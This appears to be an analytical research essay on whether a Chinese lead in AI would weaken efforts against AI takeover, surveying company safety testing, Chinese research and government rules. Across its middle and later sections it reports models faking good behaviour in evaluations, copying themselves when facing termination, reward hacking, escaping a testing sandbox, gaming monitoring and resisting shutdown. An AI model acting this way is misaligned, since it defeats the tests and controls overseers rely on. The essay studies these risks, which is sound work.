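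There are no figures for DeepSeek's safety staff. The company has a head of AI governance, who spoke about ethical guardrails at a conference in 2025, and it helped write a voluntary national standard on generative AI security that does not mention frontier risks. The company's gloomiest public remarks were about jobs and came from Chen Deli, a researcher there, who warned that AI would eventually free people from all work and so "shake society to its core". Liang rarely speaks in public. Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, so his silence is weak evidence of what he thinks about takeover.

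### Do they care less?

The simplest explanation is that the two companies care less about takeover than the American leaders do. If so, a lead would change little, because they would keep releasing models after product safety checks and use any extra time to improve the product. The developer effect would then be large, and OscarD's claim would hold even with equal leads.

DeepSeek's record fits this explanation well, but it also fits others, and the company's silence gives outsiders little evidence to distinguish between them. Z.ai's record fits less well. An indifferent company would have had no obvious reason to report a deception test to an American nonprofit, and its chief executive would have had no reason to sign a petition against the technology the company is trying to build. However, both actions required little sacrifice.

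### Do they do less because they are behind?

A more charitable explanation is that the companies trail their American competitors. If American models with similar abilities have been in use for months without disaster, a Chinese company can reasonably expect its own to be harmless and skip the expense of testing. If this is right, its safety effort would grow as it approached the frontier, and a Chinese leader might behave much like an American one.

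The explanation depends on the companies being some way behind. In mid-2026, former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The lead is probably shorter in some areas. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes tests by Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, in which GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found that people who download GLM-5.3 can weaken its refusals.

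GLM-5.3's American equivalents had existed for months, but their developer, Anthropic, had restricted access to them because of what they could do. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, it made the same ability available to anyone. A follower can therefore add a new danger without advancing the frontier.

Meta and xAI also trail Anthropic and OpenAI, so they allow a rough check on whether being behind explains the gap in published testing. If it does, their published testing should look like that of the Chinese companies. The next table gives what the Future of Life Institute found for one recent model from each company.

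| Model | Biological and chemical risk | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Deception or scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 | Tested | Tested | Nothing published | Two benchmarks |
| Z.ai's GLM-5 | No details | Capability score only | Nothing published | Nothing published |
| DeepSeek's V4 | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published |

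Both American followers published more than either Chinese company, and Meta published far more. Meta examined whether Muse Spark might sabotage AI research or copy itself out of the company's control, and had Apollo Research, an organisation that specialises in AI deception, test the model too. Meta rated the risk of loss of control "moderate or lower". xAI is also behind and also has a failing grade, but it published results in three of the four areas, so being behind cannot explain why DeepSeek published nothing.

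Testing is only part of safety effort, though. On the two benchmarks, Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and more manipulative than its predecessor, and xAI released it anyway. Meta's record fits even less well with the expectation that effort rises with capability. In 2024, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called AI deception a longer-term theoretical risk. By 2026, with new people in charge of AI and a stronger model, the company had added loss of control to its safety framework. In the same revision, it replaced its rule that it would stop development at the most critical risk level with a promise to develop with mitigations. As Meta came closer to the frontier, it looked harder for danger but became less willing to commit to stopping.

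Z.ai's conduct in 2026 gives the follower explanation its best support. GLM-5 came out in February with almost no published safety work. Six months later, when its model matched Anthropic's in one dangerous field, Z.ai delayed the weights, added safeguards and tightened the licence, and with GLM-5.4 it stopped promising a release date. But Z.ai was responding to a danger that security firms could measure, and there may be no such warning of misalignment. A company that waits for evidence of danger could take the lead with ten people working on product safety and no published research on extreme risks. It would then have to build its expertise while its rivals were catching up.

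### Is it the government's job?

Labenz guesses that Chinese companies leave standard-setting to the state. If so, a Chinese company in the lead would instead do roughly what Beijing required. Its effort could rise sharply, along with the rest of the industry's, as soon as regulators issued rules on loss of control, but might hardly rise otherwise.

This explanation fits Z.ai, whose notification policy and emergency line both lead to the authorities, and DeepSeek, which has helped write a national standard but published none of its own. American companies also respond to governments. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and the Future of Life Institute notes that American companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The law may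 therefore explain some of the difference in the table, but it doesn't explain all of it, since xAI published its results for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, before the Californian law took effect.

Deference to the state explains the lack of a framework better than the lack of tests. A company can report whether its own model deceives people without taking over the government's role, and five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations of some kind, according to Cognitive Revolution. Z.ai promised a framework in Seoul without waiting for Beijing to ask for one, and no known rule required it to delay the weights of GLM-5.3. When the institute asked why the company's plan for controlling advanced AI was still private, the company cited scientific uncertainty rather than saying that such plans are a matter for the state.

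## Shanghai AI Laboratory and Chinese research on loss of control

If a Chinese project took the lead, its ability to resolve the scientific uncertainty that Z.ai cites would depend partly on how many people in China study the problem. One of the main arguments for the developer effect is OscarD's claim that far fewer people in China than in the West deeply understand the risk of AI takeover. If that claim is wrong, the case for the effect is weaker.

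Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed institution that trains its own models, called InternLM. According to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the think tank IAPS, the laboratory mainly exists to support Chinese industry and make technical breakthroughs, and safety is not its stated focus. Safety research has to compete with that wider mission for resources. But according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, the laboratory has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese research on frontier safety. Its director, Zhou Bowen, spent over a decade at IBM in the United States and then led AI at the retailer JD.com. He also chairs the national working group on AI safety standards.

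### The 45-degree line

Zhou's best-known idea is that safety should rise as fast as capability, which the diagonal on Concordia's chart represents. He introduced it in a speech at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, and Chinese researchers now use it widely. Labenz found that few of them dispute that China is below the diagonal today.

The rule would require the most safety work from the project with the most capable model, and a leader whose safety work had fallen behind would have to let it catch up before advancing capability. But capability and safety have no common unit, so whoever designs the two scores also decides how much safety work a given gain in capability requires. The rule also sets a rate of improvement but no starting level, so a developer could begin with very poor safety, improve at the required rate, and still lose control of its models.

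The paper that sets out the idea sorts safety techniques into three layers: training that makes a model behave roughly as intended, methods for intervening in how it works, and methods that let it reflect on its own values. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, questions some of this sorting because two similar kinds of training are in different layers and some of the listed "techniques" are really research goals. One of these goals is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a model from its internal workings. The essay also questions SafeWork-R1, a model that Zhou presents as safe by design, because its training doesn't obviously differ from the standard method.

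### Red lines, yellow lines and three zones

In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia also published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Its red lines are intolerable outcomes, and its yellow lines are early warnings. The framework bases both on where a model runs, who or what might cause harm with it, and what the model can do.

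Test results then determine each model's zone. Green-zone models need only routine monitoring, while yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For red-zone models, the developer must suspend "development and/or deployment". The "or" matters for takeover because a developer could comply by no longer selling a misaligned model while still using it internally to write code and train its successor.

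Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework to 18 models, eight Chinese and ten Western, including DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. None crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the tests in February 2026 for 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese, in a paper with the same title. Three of the risk areas bear most directly on takeover.

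| Risk area | What the laboratory looks for | Result in July 2025 | Added in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Lying under pressure, or underperforming on purpose in tests | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Whether a little bad training data makes a model dishonest in general |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share the developer's aims while pursuing others | All models green | Whether agents pick up unsafe habits from their own memories and tools |
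| Self-replication | Installing a full working copy on other machines without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Copying when resources are limited and the model faces termination |

The February results on deception are the most worrying. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated areas when only 1 to 5 per cent of its training examples were flawed. Reducing that share improved honesty only slightly. A company that trains on feedback from millions of users may struggle to keep the share of flawed examples that low.

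They also studied agents that store memories and build their own tools. Such an agent can learn an unsafe shortcut on one task and reuse it on the next. Explicit reminders to be safe gave only superficial protection. Agents that spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe.

These experiments look for early signs of takeover, so at least one important Chinese institution understands the problem well enough to test for it. But the laboratory tests models that other companies have already released, so a red-zone result might come too late. Its framework is also voluntary, so the model's developer could ignore the result.

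### Models that copy themselves or recognise a test

*Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, a Chinese paper, appeared in December 2024. Seven months later, Shanghai AI Lab tested models for self-replication and found none over its own red line. The two groups may have put the line in different places. AI has advanced so much since 2024 that the dispute over those models is mostly of historical interest, but the distinction between what a model can do and what it would try to do still matters. The ability to copy itself would help a model escape control, but it doesn't show that the model would try to escape. In 2026, the lab ran tests that threatened models with termination, which come closer to showing whether they would try.

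*Evaluation Faking*, a Chinese paper from 2025, revised in 2026, deals with observer effects, a problem for all such tests because a model may behave differently when it is being evaluated. Cognitive Revolution compares the paper with Anthropic's research on whether models can detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, a green-zone rating is weak evidence that it is safe. This risk probably grows with capability, so the laboratory's results would be least reliable for the leading project's models.

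Researchers outside Shanghai also do this work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) presents another framework for evaluating frontier risks. Several of the researchers work at a Beijing laboratory for "superalignment", the problem of aligning AI that is more capable than people. The last author, Yi Zeng, also reviewed companies for the *AI Safety Index*.

### How large is the field?

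Concordia has counted Chinese papers on frontier AI safety since 2023. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it reported an average of six a month for seven months from the spring of 2023, and nearly 15 a month for the next six. It counted a paper only if it studied frontier models and Chinese authors had a substantial part in the research. Concordia also identified 11 key research groups, mostly in universities. Each group had to have a senior researcher who had guided at least three of the papers.

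Concordia published its 2026 edition in July, along with a website for exploring its database. Cognitive Revolution reports that the database shows 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, and calls this a more than tenfold rise from "a couple" a month in 2023. Measured from Concordia's earlier figure of six a month, the rise is eightfold to tenfold.

Labenz estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries publish 50 to a few hundred safety papers a month. At the bottom of that range the Chinese field would be about as large as the Western one, and at the top the West might publish six times as much. This is one person's rough estimate, and it doesn't apply Concordia's inclusion rules to Western papers or adjust for quality. Even so, the gap is far smaller than the one between companies in the *AI Safety Index*, where American companies had thirty times as many safety papers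 as Chinese ones. China's shortage of published safety research seems much worse inside its companies than outside them.

Only some of these papers concern takeover. Alignment was the largest category in Concordia's 2024 report, but it included work on making models forget information and on how they understand human values in different languages. Interpretability research, which might help find hidden goals, was scarce. The report also found researchers at Tianjin University testing models for power-seeking. By 2026, according to Cognitive Revolution, Chinese groups had published a benchmark for deception and a study of models that comply on the surface while their internal representations remain unaligned. The LessWrong commenter suspected that Chinese safety research mostly deals with factual errors and politically awkward answers, but that description is wrong for at least part of the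 field.

But OscarD's word was "deeply", and a paper count can't measure depth. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. In 2021 he and six co-authors published one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of the risks of artificial general intelligence. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds parts of that paper incoherent. For instance, the paper recommends evolutionary algorithms for giving AI human values, then a paragraph later calls the same approach extremely difficult. The essay's broader criticism is that such views have not faced rigorous debate. Huang clearly knows the arguments and has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, yet his own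 academy produces little safety research.

Many Chinese readers know the arguments too. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* estimates that *AI 2027*, an American scenario about the race to superintelligence, probably had over a million readers in China. But a Chinese professor who has published extensively on AI safety told Labenz that colleagues did not read it because it was "too political". The professor was also surprised to hear that Americans talk over lunch about their estimates of the chance of doom.

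Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely in the near term. A leading project that took the same view would put little effort into preventing AI takeover, even though it recognized the risk.

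### Universities, money and the Tsinghua hub

Much of Western safety research began in small nonprofits, where a few people with an unpopular idea needed only one rich donor. China has hardly any such nonprofits, and most of its safety researchers work at universities. They can publish on loss of control, but their jobs and promotions depend on institutions with other priorities.

A ChinaTalk article attributes the difference more to money and law than to belief. Its writer, who used to live in Beijing, met many talented people there who would have loved to work on AI safety full time but had almost nowhere to do it. Chinese law places charity under the leadership of the Communist Party, and foreign nonprofits must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. Many Chinese nonprofits used to get 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad, but after the foreign-nonprofit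 law of 2016 they got that share from within China. Domestic donors mostly prefer health and education. The writer estimates that Western philanthropy for AI safety is worth $250 million to $600 million a year, while independent safety work in China has "basically no money".

Private safety firms don't fill the gap in research on AI takeover. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a market in which vendors charge companies for help with the government's approval process. A firm that earns its money from compliance work has little reason to study takeover unless the rules require it.

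China's self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But ChinaTalk points out that it is a network of people who already work elsewhere, with no budget or staff of its own.

Tsinghua University's College of AI made a newer attempt to build a community in July 2026, when it opened an AI safety hub. Speakers at the launch, which Labenz attended, said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, where safety researchers work side by side. They plan to send students abroad and host foreign residents. In their slides, they credited earlier work by METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Labenz found no English-language coverage of the event, so Westerners who rely on sources in English may underestimate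 the Chinese field. The hub is too new for anyone to know how much research it will produce.

If a Chinese company took the lead, money would no longer be the obstacle, because the company could pay for a large safety team itself. But it might struggle to find experienced people, because few Chinese graduates have been able to make a career in the field.

### Does the research reach the companies?

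Published test results suggest that developers use little of this knowledge when releasing models. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports a review by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

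The percentage may make the companies look worse than they are. They averaged 95 releases each, so most of these models cannot have been at the frontier, and the companies may have tested some of them privately. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers. However, not one frontier text model had tests in all three areas, which is harder to excuse.

Company engineers run into alignment problems whether or not they read the academic papers. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute examines what Chinese developers disclose about reward hacking, where an AI system scores well without doing the task as intended. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that developers can't simply patch reward hacking, because it follows inevitably from prolonged training towards an imperfect objective. This is close to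 the basic argument for expecting misaligned AI. Other company papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed, and some that crashed internal systems.

So the companies have practical reasons to learn about misalignment, and some are responding. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on DeepSeek's measures against reward hacking by agents. But reward hacking also makes products worse, so a company would want to reduce it even if it had never considered takeover. Work on hidden goals that don't yet harm the product would be better evidence of concern about takeover.

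The most direct link between researchers and a company is a framework that Z.ai helped to write. Five of its contributors came from Concordia and three from Z.ai. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapt the framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia to open-weight models. They adopt the red and yellow lines from the second version of the original framework, including those for loss of control, and argue that developers should set stricter triggers before releasing weights. The document gives guidance to developers in general, so it doesn't replace the company framework that Z.ai promised in Seoul.

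Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control off their list of the specific risks of open weights because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Yet they include the ability to game monitoring after deployment among the flaws that can spread through copies of an open model, and they add that nobody can make downstream users install a fix. A misaligned model with that ability would be harder to contain once it was public. They say they will add loss of control if evidence emerges. That standard is reasonable for an ordinary product risk, but the evidence for loss of control might be a model that has already escaped control.

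### Could a Chinese leader copy Western methods?

A leading Chinese AI project could draw on safety work done elsewhere. Shanghai AI Lab already uses Inspect AI, a free testing tool from the UK government's AI institute. By 2024, Chinese researchers were trying to improve Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles. Labenz also saw a presentation in Shanghai on isolating a model's dangerous abilities so that its developer could switch them off. The work presented closely resembled recent work by AE Studio and Anthropic. One large Chinese technology company has an AI agent read American discussion of AI safety every day and report on it.

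This weakens OscarD's argument from numbers. If the best methods are public, a leading project needs one team that can apply them, and it doesn't matter much how many other people in the country could have thought of them. China clearly has enough researchers for such a team.

A published method still takes compute and time to use, so publication doesn't help a company that won't pay for monitoring. No one has published a method known to work on AI far more capable than people. The leading American developers have no complete solution for a Chinese project to copy, so at best it would start with the same unproven tools.

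Copying also works better for a follower than for a leader. The project with the most capable model will be the first to encounter any new kinds of deception that model is capable of. If a leading Chinese project published its weights, Western researchers could help by experimenting on the model directly. If it kept the weights private to protect its lead, they would have only weaker models to study, and the Chinese project would have to do more of the research itself.

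## China's government: rules, delays and statements on loss of control

Even if Chinese developers make little use of research on misalignment, their government could force them to do more. The June 2026 LessWrong essay disputing OscarD's claim predicts that it would. The government has delayed Chinese AI companies several times, most clearly in 2023. But those cases are relevant to AI takeover only if the government was worried about a similar danger, or if the delay stopped companies from building more capable models.

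### The release delay of 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese companies hurried to build rivals. Baidu, which owns China's largest search engine, presented its Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but let people try it only by invitation. On 11 April, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and oversees censorship, published draft rules on generative AI. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, appeared in July and took effect on 15 August. On 31 August, five and a half months after Ernie Bot was presented, Baidu opened it to everyone, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and several other companies opened their chatbots the same day.

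The government's final rules were easier on companies than its draft. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), specialists brought together by a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy described the government as relatively quick and noted that it had revised the draft significantly. The draft required chatbots to produce true and accurate content, which no language model can guarantee, while the final rules required only effective measures to improve accuracy.

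Under the Interim Measures, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. In practice, the company tests its own model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which checks them and passes the application to Beijing. Officials can also prompt the model themselves. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

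TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, specified the tests in February 2024, six months after the first approvals. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 per cent of them.

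Eight of the 31 risks come under "core socialist values". These include subverting state power and damaging the country's image, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. Of the others, nine concern discrimination, seven concern the rights of individuals, five concern commercial offences such as breach of copyright, and two concern unreliable answers. Political content therefore makes up no more than a quarter of the list, but it seems to matter more than that in practice. Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, writes in the opinion article *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* that the main purpose of the official review is to check that models comply with censorship. TC260 advised companies to watch for AI that deceives people or copies itself, but it set no test for either.

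The delay shows that Beijing will make its companies give up users and revenue even while a foreign rival is ahead of them, and that they will comply. This is evidence that the Chinese state might one day halt a dangerous project. But the delay gave the government control over what chatbots tell the public, which does nothing to prevent takeover. The companies also kept training models. Zhipu published the weights of a new one, ChatGLM2-6B, in June 2023, two months before it could open its own chatbot to the public.

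Later restrictions also had motives unrelated to takeover. Sacks reports that new rules on companion chatbots, which aim to prevent self-harm and suicide, worried many of the Chinese companies she visited in the summer of 2026, and some removed their AI agents from app stores. Drivers in Wuhan protested when Baidu's driverless taxis threatened their livelihoods, and the protests got the leadership's attention. Sacks thinks rules tend to follow domestic incidents because the party has to look responsive to stay in power.

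That habit could help if misaligned AI causes small accidents first. One warning came in August 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the British AI Security Institute's testing sandbox, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But a government that waits for incidents will act too late if the first serious one leaves no chance to recover.

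### What Xi Jinping means by loss of control

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time and gave his most detailed speech on AI to date, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, published the English text with 29 notes as *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026). He explains that the people who write such speeches choose every word carefully.

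Two passages are relevant to takeover. In the second of his four main points, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI "is always under human control". Near the end, he said that, with AI advancing at a "staggering speed", governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Sheehan also gives a more literal translation, in which the faster the technology develops, the more promptly those measures must improve. This resembles Zhou Bowen's rule that safety should rise as fast as capability, except that Xi did not say what should happen if the measures fall behind.

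On the obvious reading, Xi wants people to keep control of machines. Sheehan identifies the first passage as the standard Chinese wording for human control over AI in the broadest sense. A government advisory committee used it in 2021, and Xi adopted it in 2023.

The second passage is more ambiguous, because it could also be about the state's control of society and of the technology society uses. Chinese officials who wanted "controllable" technology in the 2010s meant something like state sovereignty. In September 2026, according to Sacks, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as a tool of "cognitive war" that directly threatened China's political and ideological security. If the passage is about state control, an AI system that spread rumours about the party would count as a loss of control even if it did exactly what its user wanted. Sheehan also warns that the phrase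 can refer to industrial systems going wrong. Chinese has a single word, *ānquán*, for both "safety" and "security", which Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) treats as a problem in its own right.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies favours the first reading. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, she takes loss of control to mean roughly that AI systems misbehave, and says this was Xi's first known mention of such an AI-specific risk. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before, raised a broader concern about preserving human judgement and power.

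The context favours Arcesati's reading, since Xi linked loss of control to the speed of the technology rather than to hostile speech. But a leader could worry about AI systems misbehaving without having considered that a model might hide its goals from its developers.

The speech was part of a change in tone. Nine days earlier, Xi had called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes as an escalation in his rhetoric. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, links the change to China's position in the race. She writes that decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low priority while Chinese models lagged, and have become more attentive as those models approach the frontier. If she is right, taking the lead would make Beijing more attentive still,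 and its past indifference would be a poor guide to how it would act in that position. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic and whether action will follow.

The shift has required little sacrifice so far. But Xi's words matter inside China because, as Sheehan notes, people can cite them in regulatory disputes and grant applications. Researchers who work on loss of control can now cite a statement from Xi when they apply for funding.

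### What the official documents require

Chinese officials have written about AI escaping human control since well before the speech. In September 2024, TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. According to The Straits Times, the framework said that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. This scenario, which a government body endorsed, is close to a definition of AI takeover. A year later, a revised version added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and introduced a principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle guards against threats to human survival.

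The next table compares what these texts and the other main documents require of a developer, especially before or during training, when a model acquires its goals.

| Document | On loss of control | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, August 2023 | Nothing | Use lawful training data, obtain consent for personal information, set rules for data labelling |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 | AI that gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power | Nothing binding |
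| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | AI safety appears alongside pandemics and cyberattacks | Nothing before or during training |
| Revised Framework, September 2025 | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Nothing binding |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" as a security risk | Improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |

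The government's clearest warnings about loss of control are in non-binding documents, and its binding rules on training deal with data. Both versions of the Framework make recommendations to developers, but neither requires them to test the models they train for deception.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the emergency plan to tell officials how to prepare for and respond to disasters. Its mention of AI gives officials a reason to plan for AI accidents, but they may plan for other problems instead. Sheehan cautions that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt primarily with harmful content, along with some data breaches, cyberattacks and tampering with models.

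The guidelines on agents come closest to a working rule for keeping control of AI. Besides the duties in the table, they give the user the final decision over an agent's autonomous choices. These measures would help more against an agent that does something obviously wrong than against one that behaves well until it has enough power to resist.

Other projects also don't address takeover. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations (a model's false statements). Sacks mentions a September 2026 report on frontier risks, with ties to the CAC, that considers catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence and calls for evaluations before deployment. Sacks also mentions the new safety framework it complements, in which China's main standards body responds to recent incidents,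 including agents that resisted shutdown. If regulators made the recommended evaluations part of their approval tests, a model could fail for scheming, as it can now fail for its answers about Tiananmen.

### Models that the public never sees

Even that change would leave a gap in the approval rules, because the Interim Measures expressly exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. This exemption makes sense for a regulator whose main concern is the spread of information such as rumours, since the public can't use these models.

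The exemption covers some of the most dangerous cases for AI takeover, because a leading company would probably use its best model internally for months before releasing it. A Chinese company would not have to file anything under the Interim Measures during those months, and might never have to if it kept the model for its own research. Lu says the present system emphasises the safety of applications and puts only "modest requirements" on the underlying models.

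American law comes closer than Chinese law to addressing loss of control, but only in places. Congress has passed no law requiring developers to test frontier models for it. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same report, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asks how many more warnings lawmakers would need before acting.

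California has gone further with a frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, that counts a model evading its developer's control as a possible catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The leading American companies are based in California, so the law covers the projects most relevant here. But it lets each company choose its own thresholds, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for companies of this size. In December 2025, Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

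The Californian authorities ask about loss of control but have little power to stop anyone. The Cyberspace Administration of China can keep a product off the market for months without going to court, but it has used that power mainly for political control. If the Chinese government became convinced of the risk, it could change what it tests for fairly quickly, whereas an American government would first have to create the power to withhold approval. This is the best argument that the state could make up for Chinese companies' weaker efforts to prevent AI takeover, but it depends entirely on Beijing becoming convinced.

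### Growth targets

Beijing has much more definite plans for spreading AI than for controlling it. In 2017, the government set a target for the core AI industry to reach 400 billion yuan by 2025. In his Shanghai speech, Xi put the core industries of the "smart economy" at more than a trillion yuan, which Sheehan reads as a claim to have more than doubled the target. The AI+ programme of August 2025, which aims to put AI into every part of the economy, set goals of 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

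Local governments compete to support AI companies. Shanghai announced a billion yuan in AI subsidies in July 2025, including 600 million for vouchers that companies can spend on computing power. Several poorer provinces offer cheap electricity to data centres that use Chinese chips. An official who attracts a successful AI company can point to the investment and jobs it brings, but nobody has set comparable targets for research on loss of control.

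These incentives are strong evidence that the government usually puts growth first, but weaker evidence that a leading Chinese project would race recklessly towards superintelligence. AI+ is mostly meant to get existing models into factories, hospitals and offices. A government with that priority might accept a pause in frontier development if useful models stayed cheap and available. But subsidised computing power helps companies train larger models whatever its official purpose, and Chinese state media have shown no enthusiasm for a pause. When Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026, the party newspaper *Global Times* called it a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

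Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Beijing to compete hard and tighten regulation at the same time. In the DigiChina forum, she predicts more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish.

### New Chinese rules since October 2026

Schaefer's second prediction partly came true within three months. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would ban some exports and require licences for others. Effective immediately, companies had to register any such exports in advance while officials considered comments. No earlier revision of the list had included such an interim system.

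The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China's draft export rules cover the core technology of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Important data is data whose leak might endanger national security or public safety. Running such a model overseas would count as an export. A ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

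Chinese companies could lose foreign customers under the proposal, so it is a better sign of Beijing's priorities than a speech. However, a fear of losing valuable technology explains its provisions at least as well as a fear of misaligned AI does. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and other open-source exports could get automatic licences. The controls would apply only when a model left the country, so a company could train a model of any size and use it throughout China.

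A second announcement may matter more for preventing AI takeover. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the agency was speeding up legislation to supervise AI models throughout their life. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that the rules would also cover data and computing power and include safety standards from development to operation. SBS News' *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* reports that Wang told developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

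Rules on development could extend to models that a company does not release, but they could also be mostly about data and censorship, like the Interim Measures. Wang promised transition periods, regulatory sandboxes in which companies can experiment, and continued support for open AI until 2030, which suggests that the agency wants to avoid slowing the industry. The timetable is also doubtful. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, and in August 2026 a Foreign Ministry official still described China as accelerating its research into broader legislation.

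The Chinese government moves faster on dangers that are already visible. On 2 December, the industry ministry sought comment on a compulsory standard to stop humanoid robots from making their users emotionally dependent, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The standard would cover the robots' entire life cycle and require a switch to turn off their emotional mode.

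### The dialogue with the United States

A leading project in either country could accept more delay if its main rival agreed to slow down too. In September 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the next exchange by November. The two sides did not even use the same name for the dialogue, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and the State Council called a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

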